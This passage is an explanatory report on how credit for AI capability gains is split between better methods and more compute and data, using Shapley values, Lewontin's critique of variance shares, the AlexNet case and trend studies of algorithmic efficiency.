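# Ideas or resources: how credit for AI capability gains is divided between knowing what to try and having the compute and data to try it

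## The question, and what a share of the credit could mean

Artificial intelligence systems improve partly because researchers find better methods and partly because developers put more resources, mainly computing power ("compute") and data, into existing ones. In many well-known advances, a simple or decades-old method succeeded only once someone had enough hardware and data to run it at a large scale. How to divide the credit for such an advance matters for forecasting the field, because the supply of ideas and the supply of chips may grow at different speeds. Dividing it is difficult because people who agree about everything that happened can still disagree about how much credit each factor deserves.

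An exchange on the forum LessWrong in June 2023 is a small example. *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* (johnswentworth, 2023) argued that better methods were probably adding more to AI capability than growth in compute. It cited Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model that beat a larger predecessor on the same compute because it was a smaller network trained on more text. A commenter objected that this was not a better method, because Chinchilla scaled up the data, and data is as much a part of scale as network size. The reply was that knowing the data needed scaling up was algorithmic progress, even though scaling it up was not.

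The objector thought this gave too much weight to a trivial idea, because anyone with the compute would simply try it, so compute was still what mattered. The defending side answered that it didn't matter whether the idea was trivial, since DeepMind had done it and it had worked without extra compute. The objector then distinguished trivial ideas that become possible with more compute from novel ideas that would have worked on the compute of earlier years. The defending side accepted the distinction and offered to rename the two categories "compute" and "non-compute".

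People in the thread disagreed about what "credit" should mean, not about what DeepMind had done. We need a few terms to distinguish the possible meanings.

### Compute, data and the gain from a method

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the final run that produces a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Experiment compute is what a laboratory uses on trial runs to find out which ideas work. Suppose a team makes forty trial runs that use 0.1 units of compute each, then a final run that uses 2 units. The training compute is 2 units and the experiment compute is 4, so a table listing only the final run leaves out two thirds of the compute used to develop the model.

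Data means the text, images or other examples from which a model learns. It is a separate resource from compute, but processing more data takes more compute, and a larger network needs more operations for each passage of text. A laboratory with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a larger network and more data. This makes Chinchilla an awkward case, because it increased the data without increasing the compute.

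Researchers usually compare a better method with a bigger budget by measuring both in compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) sets out the calculation. Researchers train one model with the old method and another with the new method, using the same amount of compute, and measure the performance of each. They then estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new method's score, and divide that by the compute actually used. The result is the compute-equivalent gain. For example, if the new method reaches a certain score with 2 units of compute and the old method needs 10, the gain is 5×. Both models should make the best use of their compute, since otherwise the comparison favors whichever one was tuned more carefully.

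Nobody trains most of these comparison models, and Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they worked from published results and often settled for a lower bound. For example, Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 used 20 times as much training compute, so the gain from tool use on those tests is more than 20×, but we can't tell from this comparison how much more.

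The figure also depends on the test. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with extra training on human instructions and preferences, they put the gain above 3,900× at following instructions and above 130× on some other language tasks, but found no gain on many more. A single number for the gain from that method would therefore be meaningless. The figure depends as well on the reference method, the older approach used for comparison, because a gain over a poor baseline is easy to get. Performance can mean a benchmark score or something more basic such as pretraining loss, a language model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, where lower is better.

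Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. A laboratory that trains on 2 units of compute with a method worth 5× has 10 units of effective compute, so it gets the same result as it would from 10 units with the old method. If it then doubles its compute to 4 units, its effective compute rises to 20. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses the same definition in its newsletter and illustrates it with a curve of capability against compute that shifts left when methods improve.

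"Algorithmic progress" is the usual name for a fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The name is contentious because much of the fall may come from better data rather than better algorithms, and the Epoch AI newsletter prefers "software progress" to cover both. Under that term, the LessWrong objector's complaint is somewhat weaker, since a change in the data can count as software. But the change at issue was in the quantity of data, which most people would call a resource whichever term is used.

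A method is scale-independent if its gain is the same at every level of training compute, and scale-dependent if its gain changes, usually upward, as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example of a new algorithm whose gain is 2× at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 1,000× at about 10<sup>25</sup>. If a researcher somehow knows in advance that a method is scale-independent, one test at one scale is enough to measure its gain. A small test of a scale-dependent method can be badly misleading about its gain at larger scales.

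### Three questions behind the disagreement

The LessWrong commenters were answering at least three different questions. The literature has no settled names for them, so this report uses its own. The same-budget question is whether performance improved without more training compute. The earlier-budget question is whether the idea would have helped with the compute available years before. The discovery question is whether anyone could have found the idea, or shown that it worked, without the compute used to try it.

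When the defending side said that DeepMind had needed no more compute, it was answering yes to the same-budget question. The offer to rename the categories "compute" and "non-compute" fits only that question. The objector's remark that people try an idea because they have the compute to try it is about discovery. The objector's later contrast, between ideas that more compute makes possible and ideas that would have worked anyway, is about the earlier budget. So the two sides never quite contradicted each other, and the objector moved from one question to another.

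A hypothetical method shows how little the answers constrain one another. Suppose it gives a 5× gain on this year's budget but would have given none on the budget of ten years ago. Finding it took forty failed trials, which used more compute than the final run, and perhaps nobody would have persisted with them on slower machines. Someone who knew all this would have no further facts to look up, but could still be asked whether the idea or the compute deserves the credit.

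The questions also call for different evidence. Researchers can settle the same-budget question with two training runs of equal size, at least for the test and scale they use. They can partly test the earlier-budget question by running the new method on an earlier year's smaller budget and checking whether it beats that year's methods, though they would still bring today's data and know-how. The discovery question is about what people would have thought of, tried and believed in a world with less hardware. Training runs cannot answer it, so the claim that growth in compute itself causes better methods rests on looser evidence.

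Even the same-budget question depends on whether the budget is for training the model or for running it. In one technique that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, a model writes 100 candidate answers to a mathematics problem and a second model, the verifier, picks the best. Preparing the verifier takes about 0.05% of the original training compute, and the gain is above 26×, but answering a question then takes about 200 times as much compute.

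The LessWrong objector's example has the same problem. The objector contrasted Chinchilla with Tree of Thoughts, and seems to have meant the latter as a novel idea that earlier compute would have supported. In this technique, a model generates several partial lines of reasoning and searches among them. Davidson and colleagues estimated that running it takes about 100 times the usual compute, and they found too little data to estimate its gain. They also note that techniques of this kind often start working only when models are large enough. Tree of Thoughts may well be a worse example of an idea independent of compute than Chinchilla is.

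### Why inputs that need each other have no natural shares

Even if all three questions have answers, the credit is hard to split into one percentage for the idea and another for the resources, because large-scale compute and the methods that need it are each of little use without the other. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, recalled that in about 2011 the field lacked ideas more than machines. Had someone offered him a computer ten times bigger, he said, "I'm not sure what I would have even used it for" (quoted in Willison, 2024). After the GPT-3 paper of 2020, he would have had a clear use for it.

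An old comparison in the debate over heredity and environment uses the area of a rectangle. A field 20 metres long and 30 metres wide covers 600 square metres, but no particular number of those square metres is due to its length. Credit for a change in area can be divided, but the division depends on which side changes first. When a field grows from 10 by 10 metres to 20 by 30, its area rises by 500 square metres. If it is lengthened first, the added length contributes 100 square metres and the added width then contributes 400. If it is widened first, the width contributes 200 and the length then contributes 300.

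*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 1974) makes the general argument that an outcome can be divided into shares among its causes only if they act independently. Lewontin was arguing against geneticists and psychologists who divided human traits between genes and environment. If two men lay bricks, we can fairly compare their work by counting each man's bricks. But if one mixes mortar while the other lays bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick would be absurd. He thought it even more absurd to ask how much of a plant's height comes from fertiliser and how much from water, because the two interact.

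Some causes do act independently. In a standard example from physics, Sober (1994), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, considers a particle under both gravity and an electrical force. Gravity's contribution is the acceleration the particle would have had under gravity alone, and the electrical force's contribution is found the same way. The two add up to the actual acceleration, so what each force contributed is the same as the difference it made.

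They come apart as soon as the inputs interact. Take an invented case in which an old method and a new one each run on an old budget and a new, larger one, and a test gives the following scores:

| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10 | 20 |
| New method | 10 | 40 |

The new method adds nothing to the score on the old budget and doubles it on the new one. Moving from the old method on the old budget to the new method on the new budget gains 30 points. Sober's test for the particle considers what each input adds alone. The idea adds 0 points and the compute adds 10, which leaves 20 of the 30 unassigned. We can instead remove each input from the finished system. The score falls by 20 without the idea and by 30 without the compute, so the two inputs now account for 50 points of a 30-point gain. Both counts are correct, but neither divides the 30 points between the idea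 and the compute.

Scientists usually get around this problem with the analysis of variance, the method Lewontin's article criticizes. It measures how much of the variation in height across a population of plants goes with variation in water, rather than how much of one plant's height is due to water. It splits each individual's difference from the overall average into parts for genotype, environment, the interaction between the two, and random error. In the table above, the average of the four scores is 20. The new method averages 25 and the old one 15, a difference of 10 points. The new budget averages 30 and the old one 10, a difference of 20. The standard calculation attributes one sixth of the variation to the method, two thirds to compute, and one sixth to their interaction.

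Lewontin's objection is that those fractions describe the sample as much as the causes. The calculation above counted the four scores equally. Suppose instead that nine in ten models run on the new budget, with old and new methods equally common on each budget. The new method's average advantage is then 18 points, but it falls to 2 points if nine in ten models run on the old budget. Methods and compute produce scores in the same way in both cases. A sample of real AI models is never balanced by design, since it consists of whatever laboratories could afford and chose to publish in the years it covers.

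He also pointed out that a simple change in the environment can transform a trait even if it is entirely heritable in a given population, meaning that all the variation in it goes with genes. Otherwise, nobody could treat an inborn disorder of metabolism. So we can't use a share of past variation to predict what an intervention would do. Likewise, finding that compute accounted for most of some past gain would not show that a better method would add little next year, or that progress would mostly stop if compute stopped growing.

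Instead of shares, Lewontin wanted the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The AI counterpart is a table of each method's performance at each level of compute. In the invented case, that table is the four scores, and they contain everything there is to know about the case. The philosopher Northcott agrees that the analysis of variance is badly suited to measuring the strength of causes, but he thinks a better measure exists, so questions about strength need not all be confused. It clearly makes sense, for example, to ask how much the new method adds at a given budget. It adds 20 points for a laboratory that already has the new budget, and nothing yet for one still on the old budget.

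Lewontin allowed one exception. When effects are additive, meaning that the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, the shares are meaningful and don't depend on the make-up of the sample. Effective compute is a product, but taking logarithms turns it into a sum, so the exception can apply. If compute grows tenfold and a new method gives a 5× gain at every scale, effective compute grows fiftyfold. The method contributes a factor of 5, or 41% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, whichever change comes first.

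A percentage split of effective compute is only as sound as the assumption that an algorithm's gain is the same at every scale. In Forethought's illustration, the gain varies. Compute grows from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the algorithm is worth 2× at the bottom of that range and 1,000× at the top, so effective compute grows by thirteen powers of ten in all. The algorithm's share of that growth is about 2% if it is introduced at the bottom and 23% if it is introduced at the top. Epoch AI's newsletter makes the same point about its own diagram, where the simple picture requires the old and new curves to be parallel.

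### Averaging over the orders

Game theory has a rule for dividing a joint result when the order of arrival matters. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for the members of a coalition, and it works equally well for inputs to a machine. List every order in which the inputs could arrive, note what each one adds at the moment it arrives, and take the average. With an idea and a budget there are only two orders:

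- The idea arrives first and adds 0 points, since the new method on old compute still scores 10. The compute then adds 30, taking the score from 10 to 40.
- The compute arrives first and adds 10 points, taking the old method from 10 to 20. The idea then adds 20.

The idea's average is (0 + 20) / 2 = 10, and the compute's is (30 + 10) / 2 = 20. These averages are the Shapley values, and they divide the whole 30-point gain by crediting a third to the idea and two thirds to compute.

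The rule's shares always add up to the total, unlike those from the two earlier counts. Interchangeable inputs get equal shares, and an input that adds nothing in any order gets no credit. Shapley also required that when a result is the sum of two separate results, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two. He proved that no other rule meets all these conditions, so people who accept them and agree on the four scores must also agree on the shares.

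Counting both orders equally is a stipulation, though, because in any actual case the inputs arrived in one order. If the idea came first and lay unused for decades until there was enough compute to try it, a chronological account credits the idea with 0 points and the compute with 30. If the compute came first, the idea gets 20 points and the compute 10. The 20 points that require both go to whichever arrives second, which seems a poor reason for giving credit. Averaging the two orders splits those points evenly. This is a reasonable convention, and perhaps the fairest available, but no experiment could show it to be right or wrong.

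The Shapley values of 10 and 20 are the same as the differences that the analysis of variance gave when all four scores counted equally. This always happens with two inputs, because averaging over both orders amounts to assuming a sample with half its models on each budget. Lewontin's complaint about the sample therefore also applies to the Shapley value, although here the balance is at least a deliberate choice rather than a result of which models somebody happened to collect.

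The idea's share of the credit also depends on the scale of measurement. If we count doublings of the score instead of points, the rise from 10 to 40 is two doublings. The idea adds none if it comes first and one if it comes second, so it averages half a doubling, and its share drops from a third to a quarter. Neither scale is correct in general, and AI benchmarks give little basis for choosing between them, since nobody knows whether the step from 20 to 40 on a given test is worth more than the step from 10 to 20.

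It is also not obvious what should count as one input. The invented case treats "more compute" as a single input, but a bigger training run usually needs more chips and more data, and each may be useless without the other. If we count chips and data separately, there are three inputs and six possible orders. The idea adds its 20 points only when it comes last, which happens in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value falls from 10 to about 6.7. Chips and data get about 11.7 each. The idea loses a third of its credit because we counted the resources as two inputs instead of one, even though the idea and the scores are the same.

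## The 2012 ImageNet result: old methods on new hardware and new data

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an annual image-recognition contest with a neural network that became known as AlexNet. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. But the core of the method, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, was more than twenty years old.

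The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began building at Princeton in 2007. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Li planned to have students choose and label the pictures, until she and a graduate student calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, reduced that to two years. Li released ImageNet in 2009 and started the contest in 2010 with a subset of over a million images. Support vector machines, a statistical method that many researchers then preferred to neural networks, won in 2010 and 2011. The second winner barely improved on the first, so two years of access to ImageNet had done little for the methods most people were using.

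### What was old and what was new

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. Backpropagation trains the network by working out, for each connection, whether strengthening it would have reduced the error on a training example, and then adjusting it slightly. Hinton and two colleagues popularised backpropagation in 1986, though others had found it earlier. A convolutional network looks for the same small features in every part of an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. Yann LeCun combined the two in 1989 to read handwritten digits. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet differed little in design from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, apart from size. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million.

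Some of the technique was recent, including the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton ranked as the most important unusual feature of their design. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged, whereas the output of older units flattened out at both extremes, which slowed learning. In a test on a small network, ReLUs cut training time several-fold, a compute-equivalent gain of the same size, at least at that scale. The researchers wrote that they couldn't have experimented with networks as large as theirs without ReLUs.

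They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers each time the network sees a training example, so that no unit can rely on particular other units. Without it, AlexNet overfitted badly, learning the training images too closely and doing worse on new ones. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, so in effect it used extra compute to make up for a shortage of data.

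The new resources were the images and the chips. Earlier labelled datasets held tens of thousands of images, while the contest supplied 1.2 million. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics processing units (GPUs) made for video games. Krizhevsky and his colleagues had to write fast code to run convolutions on these cards. That took skill, but the code increased how many operations the cards could do per day, not how few the network needed, so it counts as a resource by the definition of training compute.

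"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" reports the separate effects of a few design choices. Spreading the network over two GPUs cut the top-five error by 1.2 percentage points, compared with a one-GPU network that had half as many feature detectors in each convolutional layer. Normalising the units' outputs also cut it by 1.2 points. AlexNet won by almost 11 points, far more than either change can explain. Every entrant had access to ImageNet, so access to data can't explain the margin either, though AlexNet could hardly have won without that data. The contest set no common limit on compute, so the result doesn't show how much of the margin came from the method.

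### Re-running a network from 1989

A small experiment by Andrej Karpathy separates the inputs better. In a March 2022 blog post, he rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader and then improved it with modern methods. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) adapted the post for teaching. LeCun's network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 tiny images. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 5.0% of the test digits. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy made substitutes by shrinking digits from a later collection. His copy trained in 90 seconds on a laptop and misread 4.09%. He then made the following changes, keeping each one as he added the next.

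| Change | Passes through the training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% |
| Modern measure of error during training | 23 | 4.38% |
| Modern rule for adjusting the connections (AdamW) | 23 | 3.59% |
| Shifting training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and ReLU | 80 | 1.59% |

With the same images and a network of the same size, modern techniques removed about 60% of the errors. But the final version took nearly four times as long to train, and would have needed almost 12 days on the Sun workstation. Within the original 23 passes, the error fell only from 4.09% to 3.59%. Karpathy also found that more passes alone didn't substantially improve the original network, so most of the gain required both the new techniques and the longer training.

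Karpathy also tried more data. Using 50,000 images instead of 7,291, with no new techniques, cut the error from 4.09% to 2.74%. Using both the new techniques and the larger dataset cut it to 1.25%. This gives us a real version of the four-score table from the previous section:

| | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 techniques | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Modern techniques | 1.59% | 1.25% |

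The techniques remove 2.50 points of error if they are added first and 1.49 if they are added after the data. The data removes 1.35 points if it is added first and 0.34 if it is added second. The Shapley values are therefore about 2.0 points for technique and 0.8 for data, or roughly 70% and 30%. Each input is worth less here when the other is present, whereas in the invented case each was worth more. This is probably because the small network was overfitting, a problem that shifted images, dropout and more images all address.

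I would not put much weight on the 70%, even for digits. The 1989 network was trained for 100 passes over 50,000 images, so it processed about 30 times as many examples as in the original run. That would have taken about three months on the Sun workstation, so part of the credit for "data" belongs to compute. Karpathy also kept the network small and left out several later inventions because they mainly help much larger networks. He thought that if he had really gone back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to keep improving the system.

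He also knew in advance which techniques were worth trying. Other researchers had found them on later hardware, though it was often modest for its day. Ten trial runs of the original network take 15 minutes on his laptop and would have taken a month in 1989. So the techniques would have worked on a 1989 machine, but it's much less clear that anyone using one would have found them.

### How long algorithms and datasets waited

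Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, looked for a general pattern in such delays. In his short 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he compared the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset in well-known AI advances.

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue's chess victory, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
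| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet on ImageNet, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

At the time of the advances, the algorithms were on average about 18 years old and the datasets just under three. He cautiously suggested that a lack of datasets might have held these advances back. AlexNet isn't on his list, but it fits the pattern, since its algorithm was 23 years old and the contest's dataset was two.

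The evidence is thin because there are only six cases, and he picked them after the fact from the most publicised successes. He didn't count datasets that led to nothing, or old algorithms that still failed when good data became available. In the pattern's favour, the algorithm is older than the dataset in all six cases.

A bigger problem is how he dated the inputs. He dated each algorithm from an early ancestor, but each dataset from roughly the version that the winning system used. GoogLeNet ran what he calls a variant of the 1989 method, and dating the variant instead would almost eliminate the delay. He dated Watson's documents from their latest update, although they came from sources such as Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, which were much more than a year old. Google gathered its translation text in the year of the breakthrough. Teams that collect data for a project will usually have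 new data when the project succeeds, whether or not a lack of data had held them back.

A recent dataset also doesn't rule out compute as the cause of the delay. The GTX 580 chips used to train AlexNet went on sale in late 2010, so they were about as new as its training images. If Wissner-Gross had included a column for hardware, his method would have given equally strong evidence for hardware as the cause.

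### Why the method waited

The reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton emphasizes compute. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods able to use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the task. He reasons that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers plan as if the compute available to them were fixed. With fixed compute, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve performance, and it does help for a while. Over a somewhat longer period, however, available compute grows enough for general methods to overtake the hand-built ones. He cites computer vision as an example, because researchers spent years designing features by hand and then discarded them.

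The history of AlexNet supports much of this. When Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton republished their paper about four years later, they recalled that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues around the time of the contest. The stated reason was that the paper used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. But AlexNet also relied on human knowledge. Its creators thought that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task, and they chose convolutional networks because these make "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images". Sutton's account allows for convolution, so the disagreement is about how much knowledge to build in.

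I think the more serious difficulty is that his lesson is hard to use in advance. Support vector machines are also a general way of learning from examples and also had access to cheaper computing, but they lost. He also drew the lesson from fields where scale had already won. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the pattern and asks which problems don't fit it.

Sutton and Wissner-Gross also disagree about why Deep Blue won at chess. Sutton attributes the win to massive search on special hardware and says learning played no large part. Wissner-Gross singles out the system's collection of 700,000 grandmaster games. We can't determine from the dates of the inputs which of them is right.

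In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020), then at Google, focuses more on the kind of hardware than the amount. She says an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need, because data had to pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory. GPUs were good at them because they were built for video games, which also need many simple calculations at once. Hooker's best evidence is a pair of experiments on recognising cats. Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. That difference is hard to explain by the general fall in the price of computing alone.

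But luck is only part of the explanation. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics, and the company kept funding it despite complaints from investors. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had scientific computing in mind rather than neural networks, so the benefit to AI was partly accidental, but Nvidia opened the chips to new uses deliberately. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes a more general reply to *The Hardware Lottery*, arguing that researchers can influence hardware design as well as adapt to it. Hinton had little such influence at first. Nvidia refused his request for a free card in 2009, even though he told the company he had just advised a thousand researchers to buy its cards.

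Better-suited hardware might also have failed if it had come earlier. The Connection Machine of 1985 had a highly parallel design, and one of its builders told Web of Stories that people tried neural networks on it but found it "thousands of times too slow". Hooker counts it among the machines built mainly for logic programming, so it is an imperfect test of hardware suited to neural networks. Still, it suggests that neural networks in the 1980s lacked enough compute as well as the right kind.

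The remaining explanation is that the field lacked people willing to keep working on an unfashionable method. This is most convincing for the last few years before 2012. By late 2010, anyone with about a thousand dollars could buy the two cards, and ImageNet was available to researchers everywhere. Yet Understanding AI reports that no team entered a deep neural network in the contest until its third year, when Hinton's did. Li had also persisted after a mentor told her that she had taken her idea "way too far".

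Hinton himself gave persistence a smaller role. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 online course, he said that earlier computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. If he was right, persistence alone could not have produced AlexNet in 1995. He also pointed to a problem of technique, saying that researchers had started their deep networks from badly chosen initial values. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, supports this point. It reports that a standard type of unit was unsuited to deep networks that start from random values.

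Hinton's persistence also seems to have included a wrong turn. In an undated talk, *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, he argued that vision systems would need to learn useful features from unlabelled images, but AlexNet learned them from labelled ones. Other groups were also training convolutional networks on GPUs by 2011, so someone else would probably have got a similar result before long. Histories of this kind also tend to leave out the people who spent decades on a method that never worked.

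I think these explanations mostly apply to different parts of the delay. From 1989 until roughly 2009, the shortage of compute and labelled images was enough to prevent a result like AlexNet's. Persistence matters for the two or three years after that, when the resources were available but few people used them.

### The three questions for AlexNet

We can only partly answer the same-budget question, because nobody seems to have compared AlexNet with the rival methods of 2012 using equal compute. ReLU gave a several-fold gain on a small network. In Karpathy's re-run, better technique gave a modest gain at equal training length and a much larger one when training ran about four times as long. OpenAI researchers later estimated that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold by 2019, so better methods could have achieved much more on AlexNet's budget.

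The newer techniques would have helped with recognizing digits in 1989, but AlexNet itself could not have been trained then. By a rough count of operations, training it took about seven million times as much compute as training LeCun's network, or around 60,000 years at the speed the Sun workstation achieved. Faster machines existed, but none was nearly fast enough, and nobody had a million labelled photographs.

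Only some of the discoveries behind AlexNet required much compute. Researchers found backpropagation and convolution with very little, and AlexNet's creators could see the benefits of ReLU and normalisation in small tests. But they couldn't establish with so little compute that a deep network would beat the alternatives on ordinary photographs. In the 1980s, researchers tried networks with many layers and got disappointing results. Many concluded that training a deep network from random starting values was too difficult, and they had no good way to discover their mistake with the computers available.

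## How trend studies divide the credit

The 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet comes from an attempt to measure how much methods improved across a whole field, rather than in one advance. Researchers have since attempted similar measurements with other data and mathematics. They mostly agree that methods have improved quickly, but their estimates of the yearly gain range from less than 2× to about 20×, and the share of credit they give to algorithms ranges from 5% to 70%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how they set up the calculation.

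### Retraining later networks to AlexNet's level

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much less computation later networks needed to match AlexNet's performance. They trained AlexNet from public code, and its five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images, a few points short of the original. They then trained later networks on the same training images and counted the operations each one used to reach that accuracy, multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network whose designers supplied the figures, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. It therefore needed about 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because the passes fell about 22-fold and the operations per image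 about twofold.

That means the required compute halved every 16 months. But newer networks didn't always need less. VGG-11, from 2014, needed 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, although it ended up more accurate. The 44× figure covers only the network that needed the least compute at each date.

The measured gain also depends on small decisions. AlexNet was within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have come out as 30×. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for reducing the size of the later networks' adjustments during training. This hardly changed final accuracy, but it often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

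"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" describes 44× as probably too low a measure of progress in image recognition. The measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, and nobody knows how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach it. It might be an enormous amount, though that figure might not mean very much.

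They multiplied the 25× efficiency gain up to 2018 by the roughly 300,000× growth in compute for the largest AI training runs since 2012, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed about 20% of that rise. They also compared the 44× efficiency gain over the full seven years with the 11× gain expected from Moore's law, the historical trend in chip density. On that comparison, algorithms contributed about 60% of the combined gain. The percentages differ because compute grew mostly through developers buying more chips and running them in parallel, and only partly through better chips. Depending on the comparison, one could defend either algorithms or hardware as the larger contributor.

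The 7.5 million is also less certain than the 44. It comes from applying a rate measured on photographs to systems that played Go and video games, and Hernandez and Brown called this part of their work speculative. They had a little evidence from other tasks, such as translation, where a 2017 network needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 one for the same quality. But they looked only at tasks where people had invested heavily and agreed there had been a lot of progress. A survey of 57 textbooks and over a thousand papers found that about half of all families of algorithms had barely improved, so a sample of successes probably overstates the typical rate.

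### How the threshold changes the answer

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected that the result depends on the accuracy the networks have to reach. An old method can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so the new method saves little. If the target is close to the best accuracy anyone has achieved, the old method may need an enormous amount of compute or may never reach it, so almost all of the improvement seems to come from algorithms. They estimated the halving time at five levels of accuracy, this time counting only the network's first guess. The last column converts their figures to yearly rates.

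| Accuracy required | Compute needed halves every | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

The halving time changes by slightly more than a factor of ten from the top row to the bottom, but nearly all of the change is in the last row. The best networks of the time reached only about 87% without extra training images, so 88% was at the limit of what anyone could achieve. The choice of target matters much less for ordinary targets. Hernandez and Brown had already tested a higher target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, and got a halving time of 17 months instead of 16.

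The estimates differ for reasons besides the threshold. AlexNet's top prediction was correct a little over 60% of the time, so the halving time in the first row should be close to Hernandez and Brown's, but it is only about half as long.

### Fitting one curve to many models

Erdil and Besiroglu's alternative was to avoid choosing a threshold. They extended a dataset of 124 published vision models and fitted a single equation to it. In this equation, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data, so a shortage of either limits the result. Effective compute, in natural logarithms, is

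C = constant + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × log(training compute)

and effective data has the same form. The term for years represents algorithms. It captures how much better a model tends to be for having come out later, given the same compute and the same number of images. The two coefficients are almost equal, so by these figures a year of better methods does as much as multiplying compute by about 2.8. Averaging over many resampled versions of the dataset, Erdil and Besiroglu put the halving time at nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

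They then used the equation to predict the accuracy of models that nobody had trained, such as a 2012 method with the compute of a decade later, and calculated Shapley values from the predictions. For the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a large transformer network, they credited 44% to algorithms, 44% to compute and 12% to data. This split applies only to that pair of models, though people sometimes take a rough version of it, 45–45–10, as the paper's general result. Algorithms received 71% of the credit for the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, which learned from the same number of images, but 25% for the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later network that learned from many more images. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones.

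In this case, the shares moved by only a point or two when Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation using the log-odds of a correct answer instead of the accuracy. The equation they used is the weaker part of the analysis. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that this approach needs a lot of data, which is scarce, and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. Erdil and Besiroglu had too little data to estimate a changing rate of improvement, so they assumed a constant one, and their result is therefore not evidence that progress was steady.

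### The equation for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. They began with a scaling law from the Chinchilla research at DeepMind, in which a model's loss falls as it gets more parameters and more training text. They then let both resources become more productive each year:

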